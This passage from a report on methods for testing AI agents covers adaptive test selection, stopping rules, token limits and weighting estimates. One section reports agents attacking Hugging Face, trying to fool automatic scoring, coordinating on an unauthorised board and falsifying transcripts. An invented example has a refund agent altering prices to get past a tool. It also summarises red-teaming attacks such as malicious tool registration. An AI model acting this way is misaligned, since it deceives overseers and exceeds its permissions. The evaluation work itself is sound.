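and the chance of adding a black ball is the same except for the crime rate. New balls therefore arrive in proportion to the two rates. Instead of discarding records, an evaluator can weight each failure by the inverse of its inclusion probability, the chance that the sampling method gave that case of being tested. When the evaluator knows how many tests each group got, it is simplest to divide failures by tests.

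In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system for planning patrols, filtering the input this way moved its predictions close to the correct rates, though they remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues say it might fail otherwise. Testers often violate the first assumption by writing harder tests for the risks that worry them most. Weighting also can't correct for a group that had no chance of being tested, such as Polish emails in an English-only plan.

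A company can therefore trust complaints more than test findings when deciding where to look next, as long as customers complain about a similar share of each kind of failure. Feedback can also arise within a single test run, when a program chooses each new test based on the results so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, so a failure in testing harmed an outside company. An incident like this can change test priorities, but choosing the right changes depends on finding the right cause. According to early reports, the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. METR found that they could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. An evaluator who trusted the early reports would have concentrated on hiding the answers, which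 would not have addressed the agents' main motive.

The tasks were part of the cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If the agents attempted all tasks equally often, they were about 47 times as likely to discuss a hard task as an easier one.

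A shop's refund agent may fail for the same reason as the agent in the hacking test, though matching incidents by intended use would probably never connect the two. If a customer insists on a refund above the order's price, the refund tool in this invented example rejects it. The agent then has an impossible task and write access to the database, so it might raise the recorded price and try again. A few tests should check for that. The incident also gives larger developers reason to test many agents running at once, the services those agents share and the monitors that watch them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so developers should also check whether agents can alter the logs later used as incident data.

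The number of agents involved is also hard to interpret without a denominator. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5% of all agents joined it. The 58% figure is more relevant to how agents behave after finding such a board, and the 3.5% figure to how often a run of this kind goes wrong. METR's analysis covered only agents that had used the board, so it provides little evidence about why the others stayed out.

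The limits of the inquiry also matter to anyone who wants to build tests on it. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. According to Forlini, the activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. METR's scope therefore excluded:

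- earlier incidents during training
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- OpenAI's investigation process
- the repairs it planned
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report

From this inquiry, METR can therefore describe what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, but not how training produced the behaviour or whether the repairs will prevent it. METR had earlier proposed that full investigations cover both questions. The Decoder reports that such an investigation would need access to training data and could take weeks or months.

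OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's, but Forlini notes that it omits the prompt the agents received. Outside evaluators therefore cannot write an exact regression test for the incident. They can try several prompts with impossible tasks and long time limits, but if the agents behave well, the evaluators will not know whether the flaw is gone or their prompts failed to trigger it.

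## Adaptive testing: letting results decide what to test next

Threat models, code scans and incident records help an evaluator plan tests before running any. In adaptive testing, the evaluator revises that plan as results come in. Suppose the invented agent makes false statements about customers' rights (C) in three of 30 tests and makes no destructive database changes (D) in another 30. The company then has to decide which risk to test next.

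An evaluator that has found a weakness could use more tests to learn which emails trigger it and how bad the statements get. Or it could test risks that have shown no failures yet, since 30 clean tests are weak evidence that a rare failure is absent. Decision theorists study this trade-off between exploitation and exploration as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler has several machines with unknown odds and chooses one to play at each turn. For an evaluator, each risk is a machine and each failure found is a win. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler values the tenth win as much as the first, while an evaluator gains little from seeing the same flaw ten times.

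### Thompson sampling

The simplest rule always tests the risk with the highest failure rate so far, so a few unlucky clean results can end the testing of a risk for good. William Thompson proposed a better rule in 1933. The evaluator counts failures and passes for each risk, and takes three steps for every test:

1. Draw a random number for each risk from the distribution Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1).
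2. Test the risk with the highest draw.
3. Add the result to that risk's counts.

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each failure rate is, given the counts. Before any tests, it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. As results come in, it narrows around the observed rate. Draws for a little-tested risk vary widely, so the rule still picks that risk some of the time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options, in which the rule picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never. The rule still picks the third because, unlike the second, it has a real chance of turning out best.

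After the first 30 tests on each risk, the distribution for C is Beta(4, 28), with a mean of 12.5%, and the distribution for D is Beta(1, 31), with a mean of about 3%. D's draw exceeds any given value *x* with probability (1 − *x*)³¹. Averaging this over the possible draws for C gives the chance that D gets the next test:

(28 × 29 × 30 × 31) / (59 × 60 × 61 × 62) ≈ 0.056

If the pattern continues, so that after 100 tests each C has failed 10 times and D never, that chance falls from 5.6% to about 0.04%, or one in 2,700. If Thompson sampling divided the whole budget of 1,000 tests between C and D from the start, and C kept failing a tenth of the time, D would get only about 45 tests, with about a 4% chance of revealing its flaw if it exists. This nearly reverses the best plan in the harm calculation, which gives D 621 tests and C 18.

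In other settings, this is what the rule's inventors and users want it to do. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states the usual guarantee in terms of regret, the shortfall in wins compared with always choosing the best option. With *K* options and *T* turns, expected regret grows no faster than √(*KT* ln *T*), so the shortfall per turn shrinks towards zero. For the invented company, this guarantees that the tests find almost as many false statements as possible, but it guarantees nothing about how much harm they avert.

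### Microsoft Research's CART

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) applied Thompson sampling to AI red teaming at Microsoft Research. Their system uses three models: a Challenger that writes the tests, a Target that responds to them, and a Judge that decides whether each response is a failure and scores its severity. In every round, the system uses past results to choose a risk category and a testing strategy. The Challenger then writes a test, sometimes starting from an existing benchmark case, and the system stores the Judge's verdict for use in the next round.

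By default, the program covers 12 risk categories, including prompt injection, hallucination and refusing harmless requests. It begins with one test in each and then uses Thompson sampling to focus on weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They allowed 1,000 rounds per run for each of two sets of text-based cases and 3,200 for cases where the Target acted as an agent with simulated tools. For comparison, they also sent the stored benchmark prompts, unchanged, to the same models.

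Every model with a baseline failed CART's tests at a higher rate than the fixed prompts. The gap was widest for agents, where the fixed prompts revealed almost no failures. The malicious tool registration category then received the largest share of the agent tests and produced the most failures. In this attack, an attacker uses an untrusted server to offer the agent a plausible-looking tool, hoping the agent will use it.

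In a shorter run, the tests concentrated quickly. The first 12 rounds, one per category, found no failures, and the first failure came in round 13. Of the 87 rounds after the initial sweep, 58 went to two categories, which left the other ten with about three tests each. The formula that picks the category counts failures but not their severity. Severity scores affect how the Challenger writes its tests and how the final report ranks the findings, but a category with trivial failures can still take tests away from one where a failure would be ruinous.

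It is hard to tell how much of CART's advantage came from choosing where to test, because the two methods did not test matched items. The baseline followed the order of the stored cases, while CART selected among them and usually rewrote the ones it chose. A CART round also needs about three model calls, compared with two for a fixed prompt. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

CART found less risk than the baseline in some areas. On standard harm benchmarks, the baseline's fixed prompts revealed some risk in how each of the seven models used its authority over tools, while CART's tests in that area revealed none for four of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tests each score is based on, and they caution that a score of zero does not prove safety.

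### Who writes the tests

In a separate study of 49 runs, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tried every pairing of seven Challengers with seven Judges. The choice of Challenger explained 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, and the choice of Judge only 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing. GPT-5.5 alone accounted for about three quarters of the Challenger effect. Kimi K2.6 failed 58% of GPT-5.5's tests on average, compared with 26% for the next best Challenger and 13% for the worst.

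This suggests that an evaluator with a fixed budget may gain more from a better test writer than from a better rule for choosing among risks, just as doubling *p* for D helped more than perfecting the split.

The study also shows that these rates do not measure prevalence. Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%, depending only on which models wrote and judged the tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results describe what the test policy discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in real deployments. Even a stable rate may not reflect prevalence. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the seven rates barely moved between 225 and 285 tests, but they had settled at values from 28% to 77%. Correcting an adaptive estimate requires, among other things, a record of how likely the program was to pick each case.

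### Different rules on the same tests

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) isolate the effect of the selection rule. They recorded 824 trials of a customer-service agent on 70 airline tasks, such as cancelling a booking. They then replayed the recordings 30 times under each rule, so every rule drew on the same results in the same shuffled order. Each task had a fixed impact score, from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action).

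The table shows the impact-weighted failures each rule found, as a percentage of what a tester with perfect foresight could have found with the same number of trials.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Failure rate × impact | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
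| Thompson draw × impact | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson draw × impact, with task features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

The second and third rules also pick a task at random a tenth of the time. The last rule uses features known in advance, such as whether a task involves a payment, to predict failures on untested tasks. These predictions helped with 50 or 100 trials but made no detectable difference with more. Thompson sampling clearly beat the simpler impact-weighted rule at 300 and 500 trials, but not at 100 to 200. The largest improvement came from replacing the equal split with any of the other rules, so a company could get most of the benefit from a rule simple enough to run in a spreadsheet.

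These conditions suit adaptive testing unusually well. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed about 43% of trials when they were split equally, and it never failed on 24 of the 70 tasks. An adaptive rule can quickly shift trials away from those 24. If a flaw showed in only one test in 1,000, as for D, there would usually be no failures to guide the rule.

The score also counts repeated failures on the same task. The best possible result with 50 trials is 50 failures on irreversible tasks, and a rule could in principle achieve that by selecting the same few failing tasks over and over. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures need not mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn against treating a task as safe when it has had few trials, because it is still unexamined.

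An earlier comparison shows that an adaptive rule can miss an effective type of attack even when failures are common. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a red team that had seven types of attack for a contest run by Amazon. In trials against Llama 3.1 8B, the team made 200 attempts rotating through the types, then another 200 with each adaptive rule. Rotation succeeded 156 times and the adaptive rules 168 to 170 times. Thompson sampling used one type for 121 of its 200 attempts and never used two others. One of those two had succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts under rotation, a record at least as good as that of the most-used type. The rule probably excluded it because of a little bad luck early on.

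Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted more of the attacks, rotation succeeded 29% of the time and Thompson sampling 70.5%. Adaptive rules therefore seem to help most when some types of test work much better than others.

### Weighting by severity

The most direct fix is to multiply each draw by *H*, the harm from missing the flaw ($20,000 for C and $10 million for D). After 100 tests each, with 10 failures for C and none for D, the weighted rule would choose D about 98% of the time instead of 0.04%.

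If no test failed, the weighted rule would split the 1,000 tests across all four listed risks roughly as follows: 700 for D, 210 for B (leaks of another customer's data), 75 for A (refunds from hidden instructions) and 15 for C. That split would avert about $475,000 of harm, compared with $479,000 under the best plan, and the rule needs no guesses about *q* or *p*.

This close match is partly luck, because the invented risks with the highest *H* also have the lowest *p* and so need the most tests. If D's flaw would show in a tenth of tests, about 70 tests would be enough, but the weighted rule would still give D about 700 if the flaw were absent.

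The weights also have to reflect how much the harms differ. On the five-point scale that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used, C would probably score 1 and D 5. With those scores, the rule would choose D only about 13% of the time after the same 100 tests of each. This is the range compression that made the risk matrix misrank D, and here it would affect every choice in the run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong impact score could lead an adaptive rule to systematically neglect serious failures.

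Weighting also doesn't stop a rule from repeatedly testing for a failure that has already been found. If D began to fail in one test in ten, the weighted rule would spend almost all the remaining budget on D, even though the company would already know enough to revoke the agent's permission to delete records.

### Minimums and exploration bonuses

A company that distrusts its figures for *H* can guarantee each risk a minimum number of tests. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that do more than their users asked, set such a minimum for each type of scenario. The minimum made the adaptive rule spread tests out instead of concentrating them on the scenarios that produced failures. If the rule had been concentrating tests, the failure rate should have risen during the runs, but it stayed between 1.6% and 6.5%, with no upward trend.

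The coverage may be worth that, but a small minimum does little for rare flaws. Suppose the company guaranteed 100 tests per risk and the adaptive rule assigned the other 600 to C. The tests on D would have about a 10% chance of catching its flaw if it exists, compared with 46% under the best plan. The whole plan would avert about $231,000, less than an equal split would.

Another option is to add a bonus for risks with few tests. A family of rules called upper confidence bound, or UCB, picks the risk with the highest value of

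observed failure rate + *c*√(ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

where *n* is the total number of tests, *nᵢ* the number on risk *i*, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. The *RedTWIZ* team used *c* = 2 and preferred this rule for choosing attack types, because it found about as many failures as the others while continuing to use all seven types. If C and D shared 1,000 tests and C kept failing a tenth of the time, UCB with that setting would give D about 300 tests, compared with 45 under Thompson sampling.

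The bonus can also outweigh the evidence when there are many options and few tests. *RedTWIZ* used UCB to choose among ten topics, and each topic got between 8.7% and 11.6% of the attempts, which is almost an equal split. *RedTWIZ* later switched to a different rule for that choice.

### Rewarding new kinds of failure

Repeats are also a problem within a single risk, because a program rewarded only for success tends to reuse whatever worked. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three training runs. One model learned to write attacks on another, with a reward for each success, while the other learned to resist. Tava measured variety by converting each attack into a numerical representation of its meaning and averaging the distances between attacks with the same harmful goal.

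By the end of training, the variety of attacks had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals achieved on the first attempt had risen from almost zero to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training. A tester who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of variety.

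Variety increased at first in two of the three runs, so an early check would have missed the decline. Part of the measured loss may reflect longer attacks, since comparing attacks of similar length reduced it to about 30%. Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results. Tava also ran no version with a different reward, so the experiment shows that variety declined but not what would prevent it.

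CART has a diversity rule meant to prevent such narrowing. The Challenger receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five highest-scoring ones, and each new test must differ from recent ones in at least three respects, such as the setting, the user's role or the language. An old pattern can return once it drops out of these lists. Zhang and colleagues did not run CART without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

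Language is the most interesting of these variations for the invented company because it could expose the unlisted risk E. In CART's text tests, Gemini's highest average risk score (3.5 out of 5) came from tests across languages. The fixed prompts included no such tests for six of the seven models.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to make automated attacks more varied lowered their success rates. It proposes defining variety by type of risk and style of attack, which at least gives the tester categories to check.

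A more principled approach gives credit only for discoveries. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) develops such a rule for electricity grids, where operators have minutes to find which of perhaps 100,000 possible faults could cause a collapse. Simulating the same dangerous fault twice is useless, so the rule estimates each source's chance of producing a new one. The estimate is the share of the source's draws that were dangerous faults seen exactly once so far, the same idea as Böhme's estimate for software tests. The rule then adds a bonus for little-used sources, as UCB does.

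Suppose C's 10 failures in 100 tests are all the same false statement about refund deadlines. No kind of failure occurred exactly once, so C's estimated chance of a new discovery is zero, the same as D's, and the two risks tie for the next test. If the 10 failures were 10 different false statements, C's estimate would be 10% and C should get more tests, but Thompson sampling treats both cases the same way.

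Bubeck and colleagues proved that their rule approaches the shortest possible search time when the sources are large, equal in size and non-overlapping, and their items are equally likely to come up. Suppose dangerous items make up 10%, 2%, 2% and 2% of four such sources, and the search continues until undiscovered dangerous items make up less than 1% of each. By the paper's formulas, splitting the tests equally among the sources would take about twice as long as the best strategy. An equal split matches the best strategy only when all the sources contain the same share of dangerous items.

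To use such a rule on an AI agent, someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, have a language model describe each error and then group errors with similar descriptions. They define the value of a set of failures as

Σ min(*nₖ*, *m*)

where *nₖ* is the number of failures of kind *k* and *m* is a cap. With a cap of three, C's ten identical failures would count as three. Because this is hard to maximise directly, their program alternates between searching for new topics and varying questions that the model has already got wrong.

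For Llama 3.1 8B, existing benchmarks produced about 241 failures that could be grouped, in four kinds, while Huang and colleagues' program found about 239, in 19 kinds. Other models showed similar gains. Some of the extra kinds may just be finer divisions, and between 32% and 51% of the failures the program found did not fit any group. The work covers questions with known answers. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends it to agents and groups failures by cause, so that each group points to a repair.

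Testers can also get more variety from the same budget by changing how they run each test. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) continues one simulated conversation in several directions instead of starting again each time. This exposed failures in 40 different airline tasks using 473,000 tokens. Repeating whole conversations took 903,000 tokens to expose failures in as many tasks.

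All these rules rely mainly on observed failures, so they offer little guidance on choosing among tests that have always passed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses that case by ranking prompts that have not yet failed, using features of their wording and the results of a shallow first round, then repeating the highest-ranked ones many times. On a safety benchmark, this method found more hidden failures for a given budget.

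The invented company could do the same within D by giving more repeat runs to long requests to cancel several orders than to simple ones. It would still need a stopping rule for tests that keep passing.

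## How much to spend on each risk before stopping

An agent that has passed 200 tests in a row may still fail the next one, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop. An evaluator can spend more on a risk by adding cases, repeating each case, or letting each attempt run longer.

### Cases, repeats and compute per attempt

Repeating tests matters because an agent's results can vary between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a 2026 paper, reports several runs of the same agent set-ups on four tasks. For 42% of the combinations of set-up and task, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

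Repeats can't replace new cases, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two effects. Suppose an evaluator runs *M* cases *N* times each, and *ρ* is the agent's true failure rate on a given case. The variance of the measured average is

(*τ*² + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] / *N*) / *M*

where *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* from case to case and E is the average over cases. More repeats shrink only the second term. The first remains however often the evaluator runs the same cases, because repeats reveal nothing about cases outside the sample.

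Suppose that a fifth of emails about customers' rights (risk C) make the invented agent fail half the time, and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is then 10%, as in the company's table. If 100 different emails are run once each, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If ten emails are run ten times each, the standard error is 6.7 points, and further repeats could not reduce it below 6.3. There is also an 11% chance that the ten emails would show no failures.

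Repeating test cases still makes sense where new ones take a lot of work to write, especially for tasks whose results vary a lot. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 controlling robots, gave four runs each to the 23 tasks whose scores varied most and one run each to the other 19. These 111 runs produced a steadier overall score than 126 runs divided equally among the tasks. Each task's runs used different layouts, so they were partly new cases.

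### Precise enough or safe enough

Some stopping rules end testing when the estimate is precise, and others when there is enough evidence to make a decision. The difference is large for risk D (destructive database changes). If the company starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 68 clean tests make it 97% probable that the rate is below 5%. A rule that requires a range five percentage points wide would end testing there. But D's flaw, if present, would show in only one test in 1,000, so 68 tests would have about a 7% chance of revealing it. The clean tests reduce the probability of the flaw only from 5% to 4.7%, and the expected loss is still about $469,000.

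A precision rule can also prolong testing unnecessarily. If the agent fails ten of its first 50 tests on C, the range is still more than 20 points wide, but a company that would never launch with a failure rate above 2% already knows it has to repair the agent.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule of the second type. After *n* tests, it calculates a margin

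*r* = √(ln(2 log₂(2*n*) / *δ*) / 2*n*)

where *δ* is the accepted chance of error. Testing stops when the observed failure rate plus *r* is no higher than the tolerated rate, or when the observed rate minus *r* is above it. The margin holds for every *n* at once, so the evaluator can look at the results after each test and stop at any time. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance to be misled.

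With that freedom, it takes many more tests to show that a failure rate is low. If *δ* is 5%, 1,000 tests without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 5.5%. Methods designed for rare failures give tighter limits.

The budget also depends on how small a difference matters to the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed results from public benchmarks. On one coding benchmark, with tests concentrated where results varied most, comparisons between agents needed 75% of the tasks when any difference counted and 25% when the margin was ten points. A live evaluator would probably do worse, because the calculation used variances known only after the runs were complete.

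The company can also stop when the next test would cost more than it is worth. Once it has run the best plan for 1,000 tests, another test is worth about $270, so it should stop at 1,000 if a test costs more than that.

### The UK AI Security Institute's optstop

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free program that stops tests for precision. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works:

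1. For each item (a single test case), it calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. Once the interval is narrower than a set width, the item gets no more repeats.
2. It does the same for each group of items, such as one model on one benchmark. The group estimate lets items differ but pulls those with few results towards the average. When the group's interval is narrow enough, the whole group stops, and the program skips any items it has not yet tried.
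3. If an interval is narrowing too slowly to reach the set width, a fallback rule stops testing once the width has almost ceased to change.
4. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. It also makes the fallback rule five times stricter.

The items have to come in random order, since a run that began with the easy ones could stop with too high a score.

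Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of scoring (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats, and the target width was five points. All the planned trials ran, and optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. Savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail scoring, the kind used for the invented agent, and 95% for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial.

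These results show that optstop estimates averages well, but they are much weaker evidence about rare events. In four of the nine settings, it would have stopped before trying every item, once after only 54 of 200. Stopping early hardly affects an average, but one of the 146 skipped items could trigger a rare failure.

The main experiment also never triggered the safeguard for low success rates, because the lowest rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on simulated results with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With fivefold caution, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Higher settings used up to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials for little extra accuracy.

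But in that test the safeguard applied to estimates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it under the default setting, so it might not have started in time. The fallback rule worked in a separate simulation, but with a threshold 100 times looser than the default, and Pilditch accepts that its behaviour under the default settings is still unknown.

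The invented company would face a further problem, because the safeguard protects against missing rare successes, not rare failures. That suits a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. But if the company scores each safe episode as a success, an agent that almost never damages the database has a near-perfect success rate, and optstop adds no caution. The company should instead score the destructive change as the "success". Under the simple calculation above, the target would then require about 348 clean tests on D instead of 68, and the best plan has 621.

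### Attempts that end too soon

A program like optstop determines how many attempts to make but treats the length of each attempt as fixed. In a test of a dangerous capability such as hacking, the reassuring result is that the model fails the task. An evaluator who cuts an attempt short may get that result from a model that could have succeeded.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, measured how much this matters. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two models were tested on all seven. Models could submit many answers per attempt, and the software summarised earlier work when it grew too long.

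| Benchmark | Type of task | Token limit per attempt | Effect of extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 10 million | +1.3 points over a limit of 7.3 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 30 million | +0.3 points over 16 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 10 million | +11.7 points over 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 5 million | +11.9 points over 64,000 |
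| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 10 million | +0.3 points over 16,000 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | One long simulated attack | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

The comparison limits in the last column are typical of published evaluations. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

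The gains in software engineering are small because published evaluations of the two software benchmarks already allow most of the tokens that help. Tokens still matter there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

Newer models generally gained more from large token limits than older ones did, because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models it tested, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who keeps last year's limit to make scores comparable may therefore underestimate new models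 by more than old ones.

Stopping a run early can make a solvable task look impossible. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security firm Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which falls as the limit rises, then climbs as unsuccessful runs use more tokens. The limit with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but an evaluator who stops there may miss later successes.

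It helps to record how each unsuccessful run ended. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were correct, 39% of the unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench ran out of tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The others ended because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. A model that repeats itself probably has no new approaches to try, at least with those tools, but one that runs out of tokens may have been partway to a solution.

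### Dropping the hardest tasks

A tight budget can also keep the hardest tasks out of an evaluation altogether. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates evaluators who drop the hardest tasks first when they cannot afford a full evaluation. The simulation uses METR's data on tasks timed by skilled people, and makes four main assumptions:

- The length of task that models complete half the time doubles about every seven months from 2025 to 2030.
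- The cost of running a task doubles when its length doubles.
- A full evaluation ranges from tasks that the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.
- An evaluator with less money keeps the easy tasks and removes hard ones until the rest are affordable.

Most of the money in a full evaluation goes to the longest tasks. Under Bova's cost formula, if a full evaluation covered tasks of one to 64 hours, half the money would cover tasks of up to about 32 hours, and a tenth would cover tasks of up to about seven hours.

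Bova counts a model as dangerous once it has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about 12 days, and compares two ways of detecting this. The usual way is a score that gives more credit for harder tasks, with a fixed danger threshold. Removing the hard tasks lowers the highest possible score but not the threshold, so even a model that completes every remaining task may not reach it. In the simulation, evaluators on reduced budgets noticed the danger late, and the smaller their budget, the more likely they were to still not have noticed it by 2030. Bova presents the results as curves and gives no delay in months. The delay is the median extra time in runs where evaluators detect the danger, so it leaves out the worst cases, in which they never detect it.

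Bova instead recommends METR's method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success at each task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Because this method can infer performance on long tasks from shorter ones, it detected the danger on time in the simulation even with much smaller budgets. But the simulation is well suited to the method, because the simulated models' success rates follow exactly this kind of curve, with a fixed slope. In METR's data, the slopes varied considerably.

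The assumed pace of progress may also be too slow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of newer METR data, estimates that task length doubles about every 4.3 months if growth is steadily exponential. At that pace, task length would grow 2.6-fold during a six-month delay, compared with 1.8-fold at Bova's pace. The reanalysis also found that four models of progress fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

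METR's method does not solve the problem of attempts that end too early. Token limits cut off attempts at the longest tasks first, and if the evaluator records those runs as failures, the fitted curve drops too early. AISI fitted such curves to its hacking tasks, and its estimates still differed sevenfold between the low and high token limits.

### Fewer attempts or longer ones

AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop partly as a response to the rising cost of long runs. In the pass-or-fail settings, it saved 59% to 84% of trials, so an evaluator with the same total budget could spend about 2.4 to 6 times as much on each remaining attempt. But those savings came from plans with ten repeats per item, and AISI says leaner plans may save less. The invented company would have no repeats to cut if each of its 621 tests on D used a different request.

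Cutting repeats is also risky for long tasks, because a single run may fail by chance. McFadyen and colleagues compared using all the tokens on one attempt with dividing them among ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing them raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On the three benchmarks where models worked with tools, the gain was just 3 to 6 percentage points and appeared only when the total was close to the token limit. With smaller totals, one long attempt was better.

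The invented company can make the same comparison for D. Suppose stopping episodes early hides half of the destructive changes. The 621 tests would then avert about $134,000 of harm instead of $231,000. If full-length episodes cost twice as much, the company could afford only 310, which would avert about $133,000. Longer episodes are therefore worth buying here if they multiply the chance of seeing the flaw by more than they multiply the cost.

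The company will rarely see D fail, so it can't measure the chance of failure directly. But it can run a few dozen long, muddled requests to the end and record when the agent issues its last database command. If many of those commands come after the tenth step, a ten-step limit would miss too much to justify the effort it saves.

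## Estimating failure rates from tests that were not chosen at random

The invented company aims its tests where failures seem likely or serious, so the share of tests that fail is a poor estimate of prevalence, the failure rate in real use. The company can often correct for this if it drew cases at random within known groups and recorded each case's chance of being selected.

### Weighting each result

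Suppose the company keeps a log of 10,000 emails, and a simple filter has flagged 500 of them as risky because they contain attachments or requests for money. The company replays 100 emails drawn at random from the 9,500 routine ones, and 400 drawn from the flagged ones, through a test copy of the agent. The agent fails on one routine email and 40 flagged ones, so the raw failure rate is 41 in 500, or 8.2%.

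That figure is far too high, because the company tested 80% of the flagged emails but only about 1% of the routine ones. Horvitz and Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. It divides each result by the email's inclusion probability, its chance of being drawn:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of emails in the log, and the sum runs over the tested emails. For email *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *πᵢ* is the inclusion probability.

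| Group | Logged emails | Tests | Failures | Inclusion probability | Weight per failure | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 1.05% | 95 | 95 |
| Flagged | 500 | 400 | 40 | 80% | 1.25 | 50 |

The agent would therefore fail on about 145 of the 10,000 emails, a rate of 1.45%. This estimate would equal the true rate for the log if averaged over many draws, but the estimate from any single draw can be far from it. With one failure in 100 tests, the failure rate on routine emails could plausibly be anything from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts the overall rate between about 0.5% and 5.7%.

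Suppose the company had left emails in other languages (risk E) out of the draw, and they make up 2% of the log. Their inclusion probability would be zero, so no weighting could correct for their absence, and the 1.45% estimate would apply only to the other 98% of emails. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if the agent fails on none of the excluded emails, to 3.4%, if it fails on all of them.

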